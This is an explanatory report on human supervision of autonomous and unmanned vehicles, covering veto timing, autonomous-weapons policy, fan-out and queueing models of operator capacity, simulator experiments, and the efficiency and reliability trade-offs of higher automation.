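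A time limit based on the average response will also fail often. If the operator usually needs 14 seconds but needs 20 seconds one time in five, one veto in five will come too late under a 15-second limit. Designers should measure the slow responses, preferably by announcing wrong actions at unexpected moments in a simulator and counting how many the operators stop.

More automation can increase the time needed. In another experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants took longer on a routing task when automation was high because they spent time checking an imperfect aid. An aid that shows the reason for its choice could shorten this check. In the storm example, it could draw the old and new routes on one map and mark any aircraft near them.

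A veto may still be useful well after the vehicle starts to act. If the helicopter is two minutes' flight from the point where the UAV turns, the operator can still send the UAV back after the turn, and a veto that comes four seconds late causes only a small detour. After a missile launch, a veto may be too late, because the operator may have no way to recall or destroy the missile.

An operator who has enough time to step in may still not know when to do so. Dekker and Woods studied this with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. They taught the participants proposed rules under which aircraft would choose their own routes and a controller would intervene only when necessary. The participants then had to resolve simulated incidents together, such as a radio failure, turbulence or a loss of cabin pressure.

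If the controllers intervened early, they had little evidence to justify overriding pilots who might well solve the problem themselves, and taking control of the traffic added to their own workload. If they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a worsening situation. A computer that alerts the controller does not remove this dilemma, because its designers must fix the threshold for an alert in advance, and Dekker and Woods found that they typically set it so that the alert comes too early or too late.

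Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is something unusual in the process, such as two aircraft getting too close. An exception is a judgement that whoever is responsible is not handling it well. A sensor can measure the distance between two aircraft, but it can't easily detect whether the pilots have already agreed on a turn. A UAV operator has the same difficulty when a gust pushes an aircraft off course, because the autopilot may be about to correct it. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 study of steelworks in which supervisors often left problems to escalate because they were unsure how their actions would affect the automatic corrections.

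A usable veto therefore requires a display that shows what the automation is already doing about a problem. It also requires an employer who accepts some unnecessary vetoes. Operators who have to justify every interruption will tend to wait for stronger evidence, which uses up the time they were given to act.

### Operator-supervised weapons in US policy

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that this includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can override. Under the European drone regulation, by contrast, an operation is not autonomous if someone can intervene.

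The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* equates supervised weapons with a human "on the loop." It notes that the directive's categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on the weapon's sophistication. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse these categories.

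The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. This is a form of the test for a real veto, because the operator must be able to act in time. But the definition sets no minimum time for a veto and does not require the weapon to announce its target first.

The Department of Defense requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons but exempts some that operators supervise. Its 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that required a quick response or came in large numbers, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, if they target equipment and not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the outlet that this change made it easier to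 develop an armed robot dog.

These exemptions cover the situations in which a veto is least effective. When twenty missiles arrive within a minute, an operator has an average of three seconds for each. The argument for automatic defence is that waiting for approval could get everyone on the base killed. Limiting the targets to equipment reduces the risk to people, but only if the software identifies the targets correctly. The Patriot system mistook the Tornado, which had two people aboard, for a missile.

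Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its link, it could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. An aircraft could finish an attack that a person had ordered, but losing the link did not permit it to choose a new target.

The rules are under revision, so the details of the 2023 text may have changed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the latest update was from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, which made the new version due in early September.

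CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover both the drone that carries the explosive and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Even an operator who conscientiously approves every launch may depend on software that has already discarded all the other possible targets.

US targeting doctrine is moving towards supervision too. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, but that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not contradict the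 new chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter concerns the future.

### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The convention is a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has two years to draft the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

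The wording was a compromise. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a treaty, which 163 states had urged a month earlier.

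The experts can build on elements of a possible instrument that they had agreed on before the conference. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons in question as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This description covers a weapon under management by exception, which attacks unless someone intervenes, but not a remotely operated drone for which a person chooses the target and decides whether to fire.

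The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The experts will have to decide how much control a veto provides. A rule that required only a human on the loop would permit a 15-second veto period and a confusing display. A stricter rule could require tests with realistic workloads to show that operators can stop a wrong attack in time.

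## How many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator who has time to veto one UAV's plan may not have time for two plans that arrive together. The number of vehicles a person can supervise depends on how often each one needs attention and how long the operator spends on it each time. Researchers combine these two quantities in a formula for fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one operator can handle.

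### The fan-out formula

Suppose a fire service watches a forest with identical UAVs. Each one searches its area alone for 300 seconds on average, until it finds something it can't interpret, such as haze that might be smoke. It then circles until the operator tells it what to do. The 300 seconds are its neglect time (NT), which is how long it can operate alone before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. The operator needs 60 seconds to look at the picture, decide and send a command. This is the interaction time (IT), which is how long it takes to bring one vehicle back to acceptable performance.

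While the first UAV searches alone, the operator can attend to five others for 60 seconds each before the first needs help again. That makes six UAVs in all:

Fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 300 / 60 + 1 = 6

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) attributes this formula to Olsen and Goodrich, who intended it for ground robots. It holds only if the vehicles are identical, do their jobs independently, and ask for help in perfect rotation, so that none of them ever waits. The operator must also notice every request immediately and switch between UAVs without losing any time.

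With six UAVs, the operator would also have to work without a break, because six interactions of 60 seconds fill the 360-second cycle. Utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy, would be 100 per cent. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse above 70 per cent. A 70 per cent limit would allow only 4.2 UAVs, even in perfect rotation.

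The neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the fire service accepts a UAV circling for two minutes, the neglect time rises to 420 seconds and the fan-out to eight, although neither the UAV nor the operator has improved. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings acknowledge that the right threshold is difficult to determine.

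### Adding the time vehicles wait

Real vehicles don't take turns, so some of them have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added wait time (WT) to the formula:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each UAV over the forest waits 60 seconds before the operator attends to it, the fan-out drops from 6 to 300 / (60 + 60) + 1 = 3.5.

Wait time includes the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the operator is busy with others, and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. A louder alarm can help the operator notice sooner, but it doesn't shorten the queue, which requires the operator to finish sooner with the other vehicles. Wait time excludes the time the operator spends working out what to do about a vehicle, because interaction time already includes it.

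Whether wait time belongs in the formula is debatable. The formula counts a minute of waiting as a minute of the operator's time. But when a UAV is in a queue, the operator is spending that minute on another UAV, and the formula has already counted it as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction, but if the formula counts some work twice, the true capacity could be higher.

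### Why each extra vehicle makes the others wait longer

The 60-second wait in the example was arbitrary. The actual wait depends on how many vehicles share the operator, and a lone UAV never queues. The finite-source queue, a standard model from queueing theory, can be used to calculate the wait. The same model fits a mechanic who looks after several machines that break down at random.

Suppose the neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT) still average 300 and 60 seconds but now follow exponential distributions. A UAV is then as likely to need help in the next second if it has just started searching as if it has been searching for ten minutes. With N vehicles, the probability that the operator is idle is 1 divided by the sum of N! / (N − k)! × (IT / NT)^k for k from 0 to N. For four UAVs, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.192 + 0.038, or about 2.51, so the operator is idle 40 per cent of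 the time and busy 60 per cent.

| UAVs | Operator busy | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out formula with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10 seconds | 5.3 |
| 3 | 47% | 23 seconds | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 39 seconds | 4.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 60 seconds | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 85 seconds | 3.1 |

An operator with five UAVs is slightly above the reported limit of 70 per cent, and one with six is well above it. The last column shows that the formula's result depends on how many UAVs the operator had when the wait was measured. A wait measured with two UAVs suggests that the operator could handle five, while a wait measured with five suggests only three or four. Only the wait measured with four UAVs gives a fan-out equal to the number of UAVs supervised.

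The table leaves out the time an operator takes to notice a request. If the operator of five UAVs takes an average of 60 seconds to notice each one, the UAVs wait 109 seconds on average instead of 60, but the operator is busy only 64 per cent of the time instead of 72, because the operator notices requests less often. The 70 per cent limit is therefore a useful warning of overload, but low utilisation does not prove that the vehicles are getting the help they need.

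### The MAUVE experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulator called MAUVE, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment. Each of 12 people supervised four identical armed UAVs on a mission against air defences. The UAVs flew planned routes by themselves, but the operator had to change the plan when, for example, a new threat appeared or headquarters cancelled a target. The operator also answered a commander's questions by text.

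Nine of the participants were military officers or trainees in the reserve officer corps, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated a UAV in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven replanning events and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time because the strike it simulated would normally last hours.

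The experimenters gave each participant one of four levels of decision support:

| Level | Help with the schedule | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times and the next expected action | The operator |
| Passive | The same information on a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | A timeline that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes | The operator |
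| Superactive | A timeline without suggestions | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

In an average session, the UAVs waited 264 seconds with problems the operator had not noticed, 35 seconds in a queue, and 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

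The category of unnoticed problems was broad, though. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) counted a wait as queueing if the operator was busy with another UAV and turned to the waiting one soon afterwards. They attributed any other wait to a loss of situation awareness if the operator was not dealing with the UAV. A problem that the operator saw and decided to leave for later could therefore be counted as unnoticed. The 264 seconds may be too high, but they are more than seven times the queueing figure, so unnoticed problems were probably still the larger cause.

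Operators tended to perform worse when problems went unnoticed for longer. The correlation between this wait time and performance was −0.89, compared with −0.59 for time spent waiting in the queue. The scoring method produced part of the −0.89 correlation, because an operator who missed a target lost the points for destroying it and also had 30 seconds added to the wait time.

Cummings and Mitchell then put the waits from the harder session into their formula. Predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. It fell least in the superactive condition, where the computer armed and fired by itself, though operators still overlooked problems. In the active condition, predicted capacity was below the four UAVs that participants were already supervising.

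### How a helpful display made things worse

The poor result in the active condition surprised the experimenters, who had expected operators to benefit from advice while staying involved. The software highlighted periods when several UAVs would need attention at once and suggested moving one of the deadlines. Operators could ask headquarters for a delay. Headquarters would almost certainly agree to a request made 15 minutes ahead, but would never agree if the deadline was imminent.

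Mitchell and colleagues observed that participants became fixated on these requests, and often kept asking for a particular delay until the last possible moment even though it would have been better to give up the target. A delay at one target also changed the arrival times at later ones, so solving one conflict could create another. While participants tried to perfect the schedule for the whole mission, they neglected UAVs that needed help immediately. Participants with only the plain table never tried to smooth out their future workload this way, and their scores were about average.

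This happened mainly when there were 13 replanning events. With seven, all four groups performed about equally well. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that the display did not show how uncertain a request was and that operators tended to treat all probabilities alike. Showing the falling chance of approval might have persuaded them to stop asking. The advice itself was not necessarily a bad idea, so the experiment is better evidence against this display than against recommendations in general.

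The superactive group had the highest average performance score, but it also destroyed targets that headquarters had cancelled. Mitchell and colleagues saw this as a danger of management by exception, while Cummings and Mitchell saw it as evidence of automation bias. All 12 participants together made one such error in the easier session and seven in the harder one, which is too few to settle the matter. The manual group, which had to fire every weapon itself, also did badly. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

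With only three people in each condition, one unusually good or bad operator could change a group's average considerably. The comparison between seven and 13 replanning events is more reliable, because every participant did both. More events led to longer queues, more unnoticed problems and lower scores.

### Testing the formulas against a team of robots

Crandall and Cummings tested whether the fan-out formulas could predict how many robots people actually managed. Twelve participants used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", along with any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a video.

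In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, participants collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but their results did not clearly improve with eight. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was four to six robots, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

The original formula gave a higher fan-out when experimenters measured interaction time and neglect time with more robots per participant. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, but neglect time rose sharply. People with two robots interrupted them to adjust their routes, while people with eight sent them deeper into the maze and left them alone. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the operator is, so an engineer cannot safely use a neglect time measured with one robot to plan for eight.

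The version with wait time gave more consistent estimates, but all were too low. Counting some of the operator's work twice would produce this error, but the experiment did not test that explanation. None of the four methods Crandall and Cummings tried consistently predicted the observed range. As the number of robots grew, participants also became worse at choosing which one to help next, which neither neglect time nor interaction time measures.

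### From one vehicle to twelve

Another way to estimate capacity is to compare experiments. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* lists nine results by control loop, all from simulations with automatic motion control. In the table, "consent" and "exception" mean management by consent and management by exception.

| Vehicles in the simulation | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles per operator |
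|---|---|---|---|
| Small UAV without extra aids | By hand | By hand | 1 |
| Small UAVs with an autopilot | Consent | By hand | 2 |
| Small UAVs with automatic alerts | By hand | Consent | 2 |
| UAVs in Ruff and colleagues' experiments | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Armed UAVs in Dunlap's experiments | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Armed UAVs attacking air defences | Consent | Short list of options, or consent | 5 |
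| Munitions searching a wide area | Automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

The number of vehicles one person can supervise generally rises with automation, especially when navigation is automated. But Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to experiments that other researchers had mostly designed for other purposes. They describe the levels as approximate and open to interpretation, and could give only a range for simulations in which the level varied. Rating the same experiments differently could produce a steeper or flatter trend.

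The vehicles also differ. Missiles and search munitions fly fast and do not come back, so the operator has little time or reason to do more than choose a target. An air traffic controller can handle 11 aircraft partly because each has a pilot on board. The missile study has the same level of mission management as studies with four UAVs, so the difference between four and 12 must come from navigation, the vehicles or the task, but the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

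Three of the nine results come from a single study by Dixon and colleagues. The experiments had no common measure of success, and in general experts watched the operators and judged whether they had performed acceptably. The maximum often depended on which numbers the experimenters tested. Ruff and colleagues, for example, tested at most four UAVs, so their result does not show that a fifth would have been too many.

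The Tomahawk study has the same limitation, which helps to explain why later reviews disagree about it. Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect missiles in flight while they performed secondary tasks. Participants had 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their situation awareness and three measures of their performance were significantly worse. Twelve was the largest number tested that people handled without this decline, but the limit could lie anywhere between 12 and 16, because Cummings and Guerlain did not test 13, 14 or 15.

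In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo cite the nine-result comparison for a practical fan-out of "12-16 robots", but the comparison gives 12, for simulated missiles. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They suggested that the 70 per cent limit on utilisation might apply to other kinds of work better than any particular number of vehicles.

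### What a number of vehicles leaves out

Utilisation is easier to apply than fan-out when the vehicles are of different kinds. Each vehicle takes up a share of the operator's time equal to IT / (NT + IT). Suppose a quadcopter inspecting a bridge can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. It takes up a third of the operator's time. A high-flying aircraft that relays radio signals needs the same 30 seconds of help but can go 570 seconds without it, so it takes up 5 per cent. An operator with two quadcopters and one relay aircraft is busy 72 per cent of the time, about as much as an operator with 14 relay aircraft.

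Supervising mixed vehicles may take more time than this sum suggests, because the operator has to recall a different set of controls and limits with each switch between vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long operators took to reorient even with identical UAVs, because their software recorded when an operator selected a UAV but not when the operator understood its situation again.

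The formula also fails when vehicles depend on each other. If the relay aircraft carrying the signals of three quadcopters drifts out of range, all four vehicles may have to stop until the operator deals with it. Links between vehicles can also save work. For example, an operator can send a whole swarm to search a valley with one command. Fan-out applies to vehicles that need individual attention, so it is a poor guide to how many aircraft such a swarm could contain.

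How often events need the operator's attention matters just as much. If haze appears over the forest twice as often, each UAV's neglect time falls from 300 to 150 seconds. In the queueing model, an operator with four UAVs is then busy 85 per cent of the time instead of 60, even though the UAVs' level of autonomy has not changed. An employer who bases the crew size on calm days will therefore have too few operators when events become more frequent.

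Vehicles may also all need help at once, whereas the queueing model assumes that their problems arise independently. If a storm forces four UAVs to change course together and the operator needs a minute to reroute each one, the last UAV waits three minutes, even if the rest of the day is quiet. Companies that supervise driverless cars remotely face the same difficulty. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), Cummings warns that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could put lives at risk.

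The number of vehicles a person supervises can be hard to count because people may not actively control every vehicle they have. In an experiment by Whetten and colleagues, people working alone had six bomb-finding robots but actively controlled an average of only 3.5 at a time. People working in pairs shared six robots and controlled 2.2 each. Each pair found about seven of the 12 bombs in 20 minutes, compared with five for a person alone. Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out (fewer robots controlled per person) does not always mean worse performance. The pairs found fewer bombs per person, but with only eight pairs and eight individuals the difference was not statistically significant.

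The people in pairs did seem to have more spare capacity. In a harder version that added mine-clearing robots, they answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone. An operator can use spare time to help a vehicle before its performance falls below the threshold. The fan-out formula leaves out this benefit because it counts all idle time as room for more vehicles.

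### Predicting overload instead of a maximum

Later models describe the work in more detail. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, uses records of real sessions to estimate how a vehicle's state changes while the operator is helping it and while the operator is attending to something else, how long the operator takes to switch, and which vehicle the operator chooses next. A simulation then combines these estimates. Because it uses the whole range of observed behaviour and not only averages, it can include the occasional long delay that ruins a mission. In a case study of simulated search and rescue, it predicted how changes to the interface and to the vehicles' autonomy would affect performance.

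To get this detail, somebody must first build the system, or at least a good simulator, and record people using it. The simple formula needs only two or three durations as inputs, so it remains useful for a rough estimate at the start of a design. For instance, if the neglect time is shorter than the interaction time, the fan-out is below two and there is little point in planning for a second vehicle.

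Other models try to detect overload while the operator is working. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted fan-out to predict failures of supervisory control in real time. A designer could use such a prediction to delay a routine request or warn a colleague, which a fixed maximum calculated before the mission does not allow.

Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson of NASA studied pilots who each supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones over San Diego (*Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*). When a temporary no-fly zone blocked a flight corridor, the pilot had to reroute two or four drones around it. The researchers trained a program to predict from the pilot's actions whether the pilot would rate the workload as high or low. It was right about 64 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of workload. Guessing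 would have been right about half the time, because the median rating divided high from low.

The time the pilot took to send the first new route was the most consistently useful clue. It includes the time needed to turn to the problem and understand it, which Cummings and Mitchell had been unable to measure separately.

The model used data from only ten pilots. Because of pandemic restrictions, they could not touch the controls and had to tell a researcher what to do, which added speaking time and split the workload between two people. The researchers also divided the data at random for testing, apparently without keeping each pilot's data together, so the model could be less accurate for new pilots.

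Every pilot in the study had 12 drones, so it did not test whether 12 were too many. Chandarana and colleagues want to use the predictions during flights, so that the system can suggest handing some drones to a less busy pilot. A program that is wrong a quarter to a third of the time might still be useful for this, if the second pilot has time to take the drones and learns enough about them before the handover.

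## Choosing the level of autonomy that is most efficient

A pilot who supervises twelve delivery drones may not be twice as efficient as one who supervises six. Efficiency depends on what the employer counts as output and as cost, so the level of autonomy that is most efficient by one measure can be the least efficient by another.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a farm uses drones to spray thistles in a field of sugar beet. Six times an hour, each drone finds a patch of thistles, hovers over it and sprays. Under management by consent, the drone waits for the operator to approve each patch before spraying. One operator can supervise four drones this way, and 2 per cent of the sprayings are wrong because they hit beets. Under management by exception, the drone sprays unless the operator vetoes it. The operator can supervise eight drones this way, but 6 per cent of the sprayings are wrong.

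| Measure | Consent, 4 drones | Exception, 8 drones | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sprayings per operator-hour | 23.5 | 45.1 | Exception |
| Correct sprayings per drone-hour | 5.9 | 5.6 | Consent |
| Net value per operator-hour if a mistake costs as much as 5 correct sprayings earn | 21.1 | 30.7 | Exception |
| Net value per operator-hour if a mistake costs as much as 20 earn | 13.9 | −12.5 | Consent |

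The first measure suits a farm that cannot find enough operators. The second suits a farm that is short of drones, and it resembles Ruff and colleagues' score, the number of targets destroyed per missile. Net value includes the damage from mistakes, so the farm has to set a price for each beet killed by mistake.

A fourth measure is how well the arrangement performs in difficult conditions. Suppose the software picks the wrong patch 8 per cent of the time. Operators under consent catch three in four of these mistakes, which leaves an error rate of 2 per cent, while operators under exception catch one in four, which leaves 6 per cent. If fog doubles the software's mistakes and operators catch the same share, the error rates rise to 4 and 12 per cent. Fog therefore adds far more dead beets under exception than under consent, although both error rates double.

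Crandall and Cummings argue that measures for a human-robot team should include the team's key performance parameters and identify the limits of its members. For example, a farm that recorded only sprayings per hour would not learn how many mistakes its operators can catch.

### When exception pays

Suppose each correct spraying adds 1 to the total and each mistake subtracts *c*. In an hour, consent yields 23.52 − 0.48*c* and exception yields 45.12 − 2.88*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 21.6 / 2.4, or 9, so exception yields more only if a mistake subtracts less than nine times what a correct spraying adds.

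Switching from consent to exception adds 24 sprayings an hour, of which 21.6 are correct and 2.4 are wrong. The error rate is 10 per cent for these additional sprayings, compared with 6 per cent overall. Consent earns more than exception once a mistake costs over 9 times what a correct spraying earns, although exception remains profitable until that ratio reaches nearly 16. A manager who looked only at the overall error rate could therefore choose exception when consent would earn more.

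In fog, the switch adds 19.2 correct sprayings and 4.8 mistakes, so the break-even point drops from 9 to 4. The cost of the extra drones lowers it too. If each drone costs as much per hour as two correct sprayings earn, the four extra drones cost as much as 8 of the 21.6 correct sprayings gained on a clear day earn, and the clear-day break-even point falls to about 5.7.

A farm that already owns eight drones could hire a second operator and have both work under consent, instead of having one operator work under exception. Two operators would produce 47.04 correct sprayings and 0.96 mistakes an hour, and one would produce 45.12 and 2.88. The second operator therefore adds 1.92 correct sprayings an hour and prevents 1.92 mistakes. If a mistake loses as much value as nine correct sprayings add, this is worth 19.2 correct sprayings an hour, and the farm gains by hiring the second operator if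 they cost less than that.

### The argument for maximum autonomy

The case for automating as much as possible depends on four premises: more autonomy frees the operator's attention, the operator uses it to supervise more vehicles, more vehicles do more useful work, and errors stay tolerable. If all four hold, the most autonomous design is the most efficient.

Hussein and Abbass cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple swarms of robots performed better on their own than when operators controlled their low-level actions. But the same research found that people were better at adapting to unstructured environments, where many unmanned vehicles have to work.

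The best evidence on the first premise is the meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect, which covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant either a higher level within one of the four stages, from acquiring information to acting, or automation of a later stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a measure rises with the degree of automation.

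| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance with working automation | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, workload fell as automation increased. It fell in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Eight experiments also gave participants a second task, which tests more directly whether they had attention to spare. More automation improved performance on that task in three experiments and made no difference in the other five. Automation can therefore free attention, but designers have to check that it does so in their own system.

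The second premise is weaker, because operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment overlooked problems even under management by exception. Operators with free time can still miss a problem because they are looking in the wrong place.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) found a similar problem with drones that use learned image recognition. They showed 26 students from a drone software course recordings of simulated missions in which drones explained their decisions on screen, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check them all.

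Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then redesigned the display to give a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence in a decision was low. For confident decisions, a coloured border drew attention to the drone and its video. This saves the operator's attention if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In one of their scenarios, however, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If the software had been confident in that mistake, the new display would have left out the explanation when the operator most needed it.

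### A cost model for combat UAVs

Testing the third premise requires comparing the work that additional vehicles do with the costs they add. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007) presents a model for this. The cost of a mission included fuel, missed targets and delays caused by people, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. The model combined experiments in a combat UAV simulator with simulated annealing, a computer search that tries many random changes to a plan and mostly keeps the ones that improve it.

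The model produced one cost curve for a theoretically perfect operator and another for a realistic one, who loses time to poor decisions, communication problems and mental overload. The best number of UAVs was between two and four, and performance worsened significantly beyond about five.

A simple example with invented costs shows how an optimal number of UAVs arises. Each UAV costs 5 in fuel. One UAV misses targets worth 120, and this loss is inversely proportional to the number of UAVs, so two miss targets worth 60. A realistic operator also causes delays that grow faster than the number of UAVs.

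| UAVs | Fuel | Missed targets | Delays | Total with a perfect operator | Total with a realistic operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 120 | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 4 | 70 | 74 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 12 | 55 | 67 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 74 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 40 | 49 | 89 |
| 6 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 110 |

Cost is lowest with three UAVs for the realistic operator and five for the perfect one. Even with a perfect operator, the fifth UAV adds almost no benefit, because four UAVs already miss few targets. If the cost of missed targets doubles, the optimum for the realistic operator rises from three UAVs to four.

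The figure of two to four vehicles therefore applies to one kind of simulated strike mission at one set of prices. A designer should not use it for crop spraying, but can use the same method of counting the operator's delays as a cost. The third premise holds only until another vehicle costs more in delays and fuel than its work is worth.

### What happens when the automation fails

In nine of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, participants had to do the work by hand after the automation failed. In five of those nine, participants did worse if they had been using more automation. The meta-analysis concludes that no degree of automation brings its routine benefits without this risk, and it therefore rejects the simple advice that a medium level is best.

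They also thought the risk rose sharply where automation goes from analysing information to choosing the action. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. One plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the situation and so can take over more easily. But only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and Manzey's research group ran both. The evidence is therefore thin, though it is still reasonable for a designer to be careful at this boundary.

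In a 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues, participants worked by hand, then with an automated aid, and finally by hand again. Some had an aid that only diagnosed faults, while others had aids that took over more of the response. The aids improved performance on both the automated task and a second task. But when participants returned to working by hand, those who had used more automation tended to do worse. This loss of manual skill occurred within a single experiment, so it cannot show how much an operator forgets over several years.

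Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish two ways an aid can fail after working well for a long time. It can give wrong advice, which people may follow because of automation bias, or it can give no advice, which people miss if they have stopped paying attention. About half the participants in Manzey's experiment, described earlier, followed wrong diagnoses. If the thistle software marks a row of beets, the operator has to reject the mark, but if it stops marking anything, the operator has to notice and find the thistles unaided. An operator could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, so a test of only one kind of failure is incomplete.

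Rare failures don't rule out a high level of autonomy. An aid that saves 12 minutes on each flight and fails once in 500 flights saves 100 hours of work between failures. That makes it worth using if a failure means losing a morning's spraying, but not if it means someone dies.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such laboratory results apply to complex work, so a UAV designer should measure recovery from failure with the actual crew and control station.

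### How reliable an aid has to be

Errors are more likely to stay tolerable if the automation is reliable. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm, must be to do more good than harm. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no difference, and then drew a line through the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. An aid that was right less than about 70 per cent of the time was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

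Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. The crossover was 0.65, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval was much wider, from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

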